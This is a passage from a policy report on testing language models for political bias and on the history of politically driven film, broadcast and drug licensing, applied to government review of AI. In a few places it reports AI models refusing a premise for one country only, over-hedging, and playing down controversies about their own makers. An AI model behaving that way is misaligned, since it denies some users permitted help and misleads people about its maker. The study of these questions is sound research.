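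Suppose a test has ten topics, and a positive difference means the model favored the left. If the difference is +0.2 on six topics and −0.3 on the other four, the slant score, which is the average, is zero and the model appears neutral. If the tester drops two of the topics on which the model favored the right, the score becomes (1.2 − 0.6) / 8, or +0.075, and the model appears to lean left. If the tester instead drops two on which it favored the left, the score is −0.05 and the same model appears to lean right. The result therefore depends on which topics the tester includes. Dropping any two topics matters less in a longer test, but someone still has to choose which ones to include.

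The zero also hides that the model treated the two sides differently on every topic. Averaging the sizes of the gaps, regardless of direction, gives 0.24. But even a model with no slant would score above zero on this measure, because two answers will differ somewhat even when politics plays no part. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test built on legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries, therefore compares its results with those from control pairs. Two Qwen3.5 models had the largest gaps over the controls. Much of their score came from rejecting a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries, which they did in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. The overall score thus combines two different faults, declining to engage and giving a worse analysis.

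Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applied the paired method to six models, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts were requests for essays, stories, jokes, analysis and opinions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models, graded whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

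Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. The Claude models ran with a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. This may have lowered GPT-5's score, though Gemini came first under the same condition. All topics counted equally, so a minor issue affected the scores as much as immigration did. Anthropic acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by public importance.

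Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of its answers. A model can therefore score as very even-handed while giving most users only the side they asked for.

### Ratings by people of different parties

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured political slant in language models by asking Americans whether they perceived it. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people then compared anonymous answers side by side and made 180,126 evaluations. The researchers average these evaluations to get each model's perceived slant, and can also break the results down by the raters' party.

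*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. This agreement is the most persuasive part of the study. People with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against their own side, which could explain the Republicans' perception but not the Democrats'. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, and raters considered the neutral answers better.

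In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run with models released by late summer 2025, in which raters judged Grok the most left-leaning. A few months later, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test. Hall's raters judged models' answers to questions such as whether the country should abolish the death penalty, while Anthropic mostly measured whether a model helps users on either side equally well. Both results can be right, because a model can lean left when it answers an open question and still write equally good essays for both sides.

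People's ratings can also define neutrality. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the average approval an answer gets from people on each side of an issue, s₁ and s₂. They discard any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. The most neutral of the remaining answers is the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, so an answer that both sides dislike equally is not neutral if a better one is available.

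To test the idea, they took 200 prompts on 20 issues from Reddit posts and had 7,434 Americans rate answers to them. Some were the models' normal answers, and others came from GPT-5.4, which was told either to take one side or to write a short paragraph for each side and acknowledge that reasonable people disagree. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the most neutral |
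|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, told to be balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

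Grok's averages were nearly equal because its opposite leanings canceled out, as in the worked example. Its answers leaned liberal on abortion and universal basic income but conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy. They were also less popular overall, so they were never the most neutral.

On average, each side's approval of the balanced answers was less than 10% lower than its approval of answers that simply agreed with it. The drop was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. One participant objected to the balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". The definition makes neutrality depend on who rates the answers. All the participants were Americans recruited online, and the same answers might not count as neutral in another country, or in the United States after opinion has shifted.

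### Grading by another model

Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat for every new model, so companies use another model as the grader. The tester gives the grader an answer and written criteria, the grader returns a score, and the tester averages the scores.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looked for five faults:

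- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side where several are legitimate;
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero, so it is unclear what score would count as unbiased.

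OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, and it attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. Most people are not asking about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If only one response in a thousand were political, a rate of 0.01% would mean that a tenth of the political ones were biased.

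In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But two graders can agree and both be wrong. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Hall reports that models' ratings of slant frequently differ from those of ordinary Americans, and argues that companies should not grade themselves in any case, because the public won't trust the result. Hall discloses paid advisory work on unrelated matters for Meta, a competitor of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's own grader placed two competitors' models slightly ahead of Claude, which counts somewhat in the company's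 favor.

A grader's instructions reflect a view of what counts as neutral, and graders can apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one merely described the issue as complex, while Claude failed such pairs for lack of substance. The two graders differed most when grading Llama 4's answers.

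*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two online encyclopedias, gave its graders a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's own policy, which could have favored Wikipedia. Repeating the assessment on 100 pairs of articles without the definition hardly changed the direction of the results, which suggests that the wording of the instructions had little effect on it. However, this check does not rule out that the graders absorbed Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training.

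### The effect of language and wording

Most of these tests are in English and about American politics. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favor of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two sets.

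Changing the language moved this neutral point by 0.284 on the scale, replacing a single word in the prompt with a near-synonym moved it by 0.163, and switching to another company's model moved it by 0.085. Part of the language effect may come from the particular translations, since all the models received the same ones. No language was consistently to one side of the others, so a tester can't correct for language with a fixed adjustment. The language effect was largest on democracy and gender and smallest on renewable energy.

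Differences among the prompts within each combination accounted for 88% of all the variation, and removing the randomness from the models' output hardly changed this. One answer to one question is therefore very weak evidence of a model's politics. Missouri's attorney general nevertheless threatened four companies over their chatbots' answers to a single request to rank presidents.

A separate check in the same study found the same weaknesses in every model, so replacing one company's model with another's would not remove them. A grader compared 12,318 pairs of passages for and against a position and found 14.5% of them uneven, with the failures concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change. The models gave better help to the side in favor 11.5 times as often as to the side against. They also hedged more when they argued against a position.

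### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be fully neutral, which they define as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They first argue that neutrality itself rests on political values. A model that treats opposing views with equal respect is committed to tolerance and civility, which some movements reject. This is true, but many people on opposite sides of ordinary disputes accept both values, and Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for them.

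They also deny that the political spectrum has a neutral point, because a moderate view is still a view. A model that proposed a compromise on every question would be promoting centrism. This is a good objection to defining neutrality as the midpoint between two parties, but a weaker one to the balanced answers that Stray and colleagues tested, which set out both cases and recommend neither.

Refusing to answer does not solve the problem, on their account, because inaction favors whichever side is already stronger. If a model will not discuss a proposed reform, its silence helps those who prefer things as they are. Hall similarly argues that neutral answers can reinforce the status quo. Stray and colleagues reply to a related criticism, that formal equality preserves existing imbalances of power. They point out that their measure gives a small group's approval as much weight as a large group's,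 and that people often disagree about which side has more power. Their reply defends balanced answers but not silence, so the premise that inaction favors the stronger side remains a strong reason not to treat refusal as the safe choice.

Another premise is that nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and outsiders can't fully know a developer's intentions. Testers instead compare the answers themselves, which they can observe. A good result therefore doesn't show how the answers affect voters or what the developer intended.

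Developers train models on text that contains biases and rely on human raters who have opinions. Because the output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer in a particular conversation. These are limits of current methods, and future methods might do better. A standard could allow for this randomness by tolerating a small number of slanted answers, though somebody would have to decide how many.

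Together, the premises make a convincing case against perfect neutrality, and a sensible rule would not require it. Fisher and colleagues accept this, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the point, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. Across a system, the developer can give every user the same answers, match the answers to each user's politics, or publish the system's leanings. The eighth way is a market that offers models with many leanings.

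Some of these approximations are incompatible. For example, a developer can't give everyone the same answer and also match each user's politics. Presenting all reasonable views makes answers longer and can make weak claims seem more credible than they are, while refusing to answer leaves users without help. A government that demands "neutrality" therefore hasn't specified what developers should build, and choosing among the eight approximations is partly a political decision.

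### Parties, arguments and facts

"Unbiased" can mean neutral between parties, balanced between arguments, or accurate about facts the parties dispute, and a model can meet one of these standards without meeting another.

Neutrality between parties is the easiest kind to test, because the tester can swap the names in a prompt. If a model writes a joke about a Democratic senator but refuses to write one about a Republican, it fails the test. A neutral model can still reach different conclusions about two politicians. For example, its summaries of their criminal records should differ if the records do.

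Balance between arguments concerns the reasons people give about an issue, and these don't always divide along party lines. In the data from Stray and colleagues, positions on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with the general divide between liberals and conservatives. A model can treat both parties alike and still leave out the arguments on one side of an issue. One of Alibaba's models, for example, answered that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime.

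Accuracy can conflict with both. Suppose a tester asks for one essay arguing that human activity is warming the climate and another arguing that it is not. A model that adds a correction only to the second essay is accurate but would lose points on even-handedness, while a model that argues both equally well would get full marks. Too much balance can also be absurd. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed that answer.

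Stray and colleagues avoid the conflict by testing only policy questions, such as whether to tax carbon, and not factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect that an answer must be factual to win approval from both sides, since people would object to misleading arguments, but they have not tested this. Someone must also decide which questions are about facts and which are about values to restrict the test this way.

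Fisher and colleagues had to make a similar decision when they tested models from 2024 and early 2025. They wanted direct answers to questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so they classed Claude 3.5 Sonnet as overcautious on the 68.8% of questions where it presented several viewpoints. But the declaration includes a right to paid holidays, and someone who thinks that right is debatable would score Claude's answers as correct. The American order has the same difficulty, because it requires models to be both truthful and neutral without explaining what a model should do when one party disputes a well-supported fact.

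### What a test can support

A bias test is most useful for comparing models, or two versions of one model, on the same prompts with the same settings and grader. The gap of about 30 points between Llama 4 and the leading models in Anthropic's test probably reflects a real difference in behavior, even though GPT-5 graded Llama more generously. The three-point gap between Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to rank them. Comparisons can also show whether a change worked, as when a neutrality instruction reduced the slant people perceived.

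Tests can also help detect deliberate slanting, especially when a gap is large and confined to a subject on which somebody had a motive. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. A tester can find this kind of slant by asking the same questions about several companies, but only if the tester thinks to ask about companies. The gap would not prove intent, which a breach of the American order's neutrality principle requires, so an agency would also need other evidence, such as the system prompt or records of how the developer trained the model.

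No pass mark is free of political judgment, because someone has to choose the test's topics, their weights, the wording, the languages and which questions count as settled. A developer that makes these choices, as Chinese companies do when they write their own question banks, can make the test easier, while officials can make it harder for a company they dislike. Publishing the questions would expose these choices, but developers could then train their models on the questions, making a false pass more likely.

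Even when everything else is held constant, the result can depend on which model does the grading. When Amayuelas and colleagues had models from three developers grade the same pairs of passages, the share judged even-handed ranged from about 86% to 97%. If an agency required 90%, whether the passages passed would depend on the grader.

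## How the review of films, broadcasters and drugs became political

The Cato Institute expects officials with power over AI releases to use it against companies they dislike. This prediction can be tested against the record of American governments, which have licensed films, broadcasters and drugs for roughly a century. The film boards' record fits the prediction well. Broadcasting regulators showed restraint for long periods and acted politically in others, while the best-known political decision about a drug was a rare exception.

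### Film censorship boards

States began licensing films before the First World War because legislators worried about what cheap, popular theaters would show to children. Ohio's 1913 law allowed a board to approve only films of a "moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in *Mutual Film Corp. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). The justices reasoned that showing films was "a business pure and simple" and not part of the press, so for the next 37 years distributors could not rely on the Constitution's protection of speech.

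Most of the boards' cuts concerned sex and crime, as legislators had intended. But a word like "harmless" let censors cut much else, and Chief Justice Earl Warren collected examples in his dissent in *Times Film Corp. v. Chicago* (1961). Kansas censors cut a senator's speech against President Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court, calling it "partisan and biased". Chicago censors banned newsreel footage of the city's police shooting at labor pickets. Memphis censors banned a comedy that showed Black and white children in school together. Warren's list shows that censors in several places moved from morals to politics and race, but not how common such cases were, since he was arguing against censorship and picked bad ones.

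In 1950 New York's film reviewers licensed *The Miracle*, an Italian film about a peasant woman who believes that the stranger who makes her pregnant is Saint Joseph. After Catholic leaders denounced the film, the state's Board of Regents, which supervised the reviewers, withdrew the license because they considered the film "sacrilegious". In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952) the Supreme Court overturned the ban and held for the first time that the First Amendment protects films. The Court warned that a censor applying such a word would be "adrift upon a boundless sea" of conflicting religious views and would tend to favor the most powerful ones.

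*Burstyn* left the boards in place. Maryland's board, whose members the governor appointed, still had to approve films that were "moral and proper" and reject any that tended, "in the judgment of the Board", to corrupt morals or incite crime. It had no deadline for its decisions. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the board. The state conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but prosecuted and convicted him anyway.

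In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction, objecting more to the board's procedure than to its taste. The justices reasoned that because a censor's business is to censor, a board may care less than a court does about free expression, and that a slow appeal makes the board's decision final in practice. In the only reported case that gave the timing, a distributor had waited four months for a first ruling and six for final vindication. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, but there were only three, and distributors presumably appealed only when they expected to win.

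The Court did not forbid states to require advance submission. It held that such a system is constitutional only with these safeguards:

1. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the film is expression the Constitution does not protect.
2. Within a specified brief period, the censor must either issue a license or go to court to stop the showing. Any restraint before the court's final decision may only preserve the status quo, for the "shortest fixed period compatible with sound judicial resolution".
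3. The procedure must assure a prompt final decision by a court.

Only a judge, after hearing both sides, can impose a lasting ban. The Court set no deadline in days, but offered as a model a New York procedure for obscene books, in which a judge held a hearing within a day after the parties' filings had established what was in dispute and ruled within two days after the hearing ended. Justices Douglas and Black would have abolished film censorship. Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the Court applied the same rules to Chicago, whose ordinance did not guarantee a prompt ruling.

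These rules shifted the burden of proof and the disadvantage of delay from the theater owner to the state. Censors found the work much less attractive when they had to sue over every film they wanted to stop, and by then few states and cities still had active boards. The last state board, Maryland's, closed in 1981.

### Broadcast licensing and the fairness doctrine

Congress began licensing radio stations systematically in 1927 because they were drowning out one another's signals. It chose the "public interest, convenience and necessity" as the criterion for allocating frequencies, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has applied it since 1934. The president nominates the commissioners and picks the chair, but the law denies the FCC "the power of censorship".

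In 1949 the FCC decided that the public interest required stations to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable hearing, a policy that became known as the fairness doctrine. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), largely because frequencies were scarce.

Politicians of both parties used the fairness doctrine, and the licensing power behind it, against their opponents. Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, later described a strategy of using fairness complaints to "challenge and harass" right-wing broadcasters until they found it too expensive to continue. In 1972 President Nixon, angry about the *Washington Post*'s Watergate reporting, said on tape that the company would have to get its television licenses renewed. Groups that included Nixon supporters then challenged the licenses of two of the company's stations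 in Florida.

The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987. It had concluded that broadcasters were avoiding controversial subjects to stay out of trouble, even though it rarely enforced the doctrine and gave them wide latitude. It also objected that its staff had to make "subjective and vague value judgments" about the balance of coverage.

A related rule, the "news distortion policy," survived and forbids stations to distort the news deliberately. Protect Democracy's *Addendum to Petition for Writ of Mandamus to the Federal Communications Commission* (2026), filed on behalf of former FCC officials who want to end the policy, traces it to the same 1949 report. The FCC considers a complaint only if there is evidence from outside the broadcast that the station's managers were involved in deliberately distorting coverage of a significant event. Between 1969 and 2019 the FCC found a violation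 in only eight cases, only one of them after 1985.

The former officials, who include five Republican and two Democratic commissioners, conclude from that figure that the policy is unnecessary and a constant temptation. The figure could also support keeping the policy, since officials hardly used it for decades. But the FCC then got a chairman who was willing to use the policy, although its wording had not changed, and that supports the former officials' view.

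### The FCC's pressure on CBS and ABC

Brendan Carr became FCC chairman in January 2025 and soon reopened a complaint that CBS had distorted the news by editing a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris. CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the FCC to approve its $8 billion takeover by the film company Skydance, because the deal included broadcast licenses. In early July, Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the same interview. The FCC approved the takeover about three weeks later.

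Skydance had meanwhile promised in writing that the new company's programming would represent viewpoints from across the political spectrum, that an ombudsman would evaluate complaints of bias for at least two years, and that the company would have no diversity programs (FCC, 2025). Carr welcomed measures that could "root out the bias" in the news.

In a footnote to its approval order, the FCC described the grant as "not conditional". An order requiring CBS to be less biased would have been very hard to defend in court, whereas a promise looks voluntary. But under the standard set out in the order, applicants must prove that a deal serves the public interest, and the commissioners must send it to a hearing if they cannot find that it does. Skydance therefore had good reason to offer changes that the FCC could not openly demand. In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez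 (2025), the FCC's only Democrat, accused the agency of using its "vast power" to push Paramount into the private settlement. The timing fits that account but does not prove it, and Skydance may have wanted to change CBS's news coverage anyway.

Carr was more open about ABC. In September 2025 its late-night host Jimmy Kimmel suggested in a monologue that Trump supporters were trying to score points from the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Carr responded, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," and said that companies could act on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC". ABC then suspended the show for nearly a week (Bauder, 2025, *Jimmy Kimmel is set to return to his late-night show*). Nexstar, which owned 32 ABC affiliates, had already announced that it would stop carrying the program. It was seeking the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger at the time (Fortune,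 2025).

Communications Daily's *Disney to Bring Back Kimmel* (2025) reports that Carr later said he had been explaining how the complaint process works. ABC attributed the suspension to comments that were "ill-timed and thus insensitive". Some station owners may really have been offended, but a company awaiting FCC approval of a merger could hardly ignore the agency's chairman, whatever it thought of the joke.

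On April 28, 2026, the day after Trump and his wife called for Kimmel's firing, the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply early for license renewal. The renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028, and the FCC had not used its power to demand them early in more than fifty years (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). Carr's stated reason was an investigation into whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's parent, broke rules against employment discrimination. He also blamed Disney for stalling over documents, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026). The FCC has the power to conduct such an investigation, but doing so does not obviously require putting every license the network owns at risk. Carr also wanted to consider whether the stations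 served the "public interest".

ABC's stations applied "under protest" in May, and the network sued in August. In September the FCC denied in court that the discrimination inquiry was a pretext (Law360, *FCC Denies Retaliatory Pretext In ABC License Renewal Probe*). Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review on November 25, finding that ABC was likely to prove retaliation for its speech. "This is not a close case," she wrote. She reasoned that because losing a license would threaten a station's existence, merely starting the proceeding would intimidate a broadcaster "of ordinary firmness" (Reason, *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses*, 2026).

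The court's order is preliminary, and the FCC expects to win eventually. Newsday's *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (2026) reports that AliKhan refused a wider request to forbid "any actions, formal or informal", that might coerce the network, because ABC had not specified the future threats. The court's protection therefore covers only one proceeding. It came almost seven months after the FCC's order, partly because AliKhan declined in August to hold the urgent hearing ABC wanted (Jacobson, *Does Denial Of ABC's Expedited Hearing Ask Aid FCC Fight?*, 2026).

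### When official pressure becomes coercion

Officials may criticize a television program or a chatbot and try to persuade its owner to change it. The Supreme Court set the limit on such efforts in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing the company's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also sent letters urging banks and insurers to reconsider their links with the NRA.

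The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA had a valid claim if its account was true. Courts ask whether an official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's tone and wording, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it referred to adverse consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) distinguishes attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce". An official can coerce without issuing an order or contacting the speaker.

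*Vullo* relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done with the listed books. The Court held this informal system unconstitutional.

Carr's remarks about Kimmel meet most of these criteria. He led the agency that licenses ABC's stations, he named the employee he wanted companies to deal with, and he mentioned consequences. The request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 is different because, even if the company took it as a threat, *Vullo* also requires that officials aim to punish or suppress speech, and they appear to have been worried about hacking.

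The NRA won on the principle but got no damages from Vullo. In 2025 the appeals court dismissed its claim against her under qualified immunity, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. That defense is now weaker for officials who repeat her conduct, but a judgment that comes seven years later is little help to a company that wants its product on sale next month.

### Plan B and the ordinary work of drug approval

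The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs to keep dangerous or useless ones off the market. Its criterion is much narrower than the "public interest", since a company must show in trials that a drug is safe and effective for its intended use. To sell the drug without a prescription, the company must also show that consumers can use it safely on their own. Career scientists normally decide whether to approve a drug.

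Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that works better the sooner a woman takes it, so waiting for a prescription makes it less effective. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. In December 2003, the agency's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 to allow sales without a prescription. But the acting head of the FDA's drug center rejected the application in May 2004, over the objections of the officials who would normally have signed the decision. He cited a lack of data on girls under 16.

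In 2006, under continuing pressure from Congress and a lawsuit, the FDA allowed sales of the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription to women aged 18 and over. In 2009 Edward Korman, a federal judge in New York, found that the agency had acted in bad faith and under political pressure. He ordered it to extend these sales to 17-year-olds and reconsider the remaining restrictions. By 2011 the FDA's scientists and its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, were ready to remove the age limit, but Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, overruled them. It was the first time a health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA.

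Sebelius argued that about a tenth of girls can become pregnant by age 11 and that the manufacturer had not studied girls that young. The gap in the data was real, but the FDA had not demanded such studies of comparable drugs. In April 2013, Korman concluded that her decision was "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" and ordered the government to end the restrictions. The administration appealed but gave up in June, about ten years after the original application.

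Officials in administrations of both parties let the politics of teenage sex influence a question about drug safety, which suggests that whoever holds the power of review will be tempted to use it politically. This was not ideological review in the sense used for AI models, because a drug has no message.

The Plan B decision was also very unusual. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, compared it with the FDA's decisions on 67 other proposals to sell a drug without a prescription, made between 1994 and 2004. Plan B was the only one the agency rejected after its advisers had recommended approval. The FDA also approves several dozen new drugs in a typical year (50 in 2024) and hundreds of generic copies, and hardly any of these decisions interest politicians. Other drugs have caused political fights, notably the abortion pill mifepristone, and the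 GAO's comparison would not detect a quiet delay or an application that a company never made. Even so, the record does not support the claim that approving products normally makes an agency political.

### The conditions that recur

| | Film boards | FCC and ABC | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | "Moral and proper" in Maryland | "Public interest" | Safe and effective without a prescription |
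| Openness | Private screening by the board | No early account of how officials chose to act | Conflicting accounts of when officials decided |
| Political control | Governor appointed Maryland's board | President nominates commissioners and picks the chair | Health secretary can overrule the FDA |
| Cost of delay | A film can miss its best opening date | Eight licenses in doubt for almost seven months | About ten years of restricted sales |
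| Speed of appeal | Four to six months in one reported case | About three months from lawsuit to injunction | Eight years from lawsuit to final order |

Vague criteria probably did the most damage, because they let an official act on political grounds without visibly breaking a rule. A Kansas censor could cut a senator's speech and still claim to be doing the job. Sebelius had no such excuse, because the FDA's scientists had written reviews, its advisers had voted in public, and Judge Korman could compare dozens of earlier decisions. Clear criteria helped him identify the interference, though they did not prevent it.

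Secrecy has the opposite effect. Katz (2026) reports in *ACLU Seeks FCC Records Behind Early ABC License Renewals* that the American Civil Liberties Union had to file a request for the FCC's records to find out how the agency had come to order the ABC review. Outsiders who cannot see the reasons for a decision have to argue from its timing, which may be coincidental.

Delay and slow appeals mattered in all three histories because they let officials penalize applicants without issuing a final ruling. During the wait, a merger partner can withdraw or a film may lose its audience. Applicants who can end the delay by giving in will often do so, even when they have a winning case.

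These three histories are remembered because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often these conditions lead to abuse. For decades the FCC had a vague standard and politically appointed leaders, yet it rarely interfered with the news. It held back largely out of custom, which the next chairman could drop. American review of AI models now meets most of these conditions, including secrecy and the lack of a formal appeal. But its central criterion is a model's ability to attack computers, which is closer to the kind of question the FDA decides than to the kind the film boards decided.

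### How far a model resembles a film

A language model can write both an essay about immigration and a working attack on a piece of software. A film can persuade or disgust people, but it can't break into a hospital's network, so the film cases are a good guide to government review of the essay but a poor guide to review of the attack.

Courts have dealt with this mixture before, in cases about computer code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court considered a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It held that code is speech, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. The same reasoning would probably support a limit on helping users break into computers, but not a rule about a model's view of immigration.

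In 1999 an appeals panel applied the *Freedman* safeguards to export control, the same kind of power that the Commerce Department used to shut down Fable and Mythos. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a federal license to publish the source code of an encryption program. The panel ruled the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had neither firm deadlines nor adequate court review. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so *Bernstein* is not a precedent. The comparison is also imperfect, because Bernstein wanted to publish text that other researchers could read, while the 2026 directive cut off access to a running service.

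Reviewers who test only for dangerous abilities might not have to give developers every *Freedman* safeguard. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city does not have to provide all of them when it issues permits for large events in parks, because it is not judging what anyone will say there. The city still needs adequate standards, and applicants must be able to go to court. If officials testing a model for hacking also began to weigh its opinions, the case for requiring all the safeguards would be much stronger.

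If a court wrongly allowed a film, a censor could still stop later showings, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. This is a reason to let the government briefly hold back a dangerous model before proving its case. But it also makes that power more tempting to abuse, because an official who dislikes a company can always cite an irreversible risk.

### What courts have ruled about model output

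The best-known ruling on whether a language model's answers are speech is still the one against Character Technologies in Florida. A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with its chatbot. The judge was not yet willing to treat the output as speech because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

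The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question, but its opinions in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which protected platforms' editorial choices, hint at both answers. The majority wrote that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether the protection would still apply if a company left those choices to an AI tool. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to block content but not its recommendations. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) argues that this distinction is badly mistaken. If other judges accept the distinction, a developer might find it harder to defend its model's answers than its refusals.

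More rulings are likely. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a case in which the plaintiff says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the mass shooting at Florida State University. xAI has sued to block a Minnesota ban on tools that digitally undress people in photographs. Both cases concern harm to particular people rather than political opinions, so either company could lose without officials gaining any power over a model's politics.

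Courts could treat AI output as speech and still hold developers liable for some of the harm it causes, which commentators on the two sides sometimes miss. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that model output is speech, and that if it isn't treated as speech, the government will decide which answers an AI may give. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants courts to hold developers accountable for the harm their products cause. People can already sue over some harmful speech, such as defamation, while the Constitution forbids officials to punish a political view. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected both the claim that everything a chatbot produces is speech and the claim that none of it is. Iorio still thought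 official control over the viewpoints people see was probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area.

Users' rights may matter more than the model's. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read it, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign governments behind it had any. By the same reasoning, a rule against chatbots with disfavored political views could violate their users' rights, even if a court decides that the model has no speech rights.

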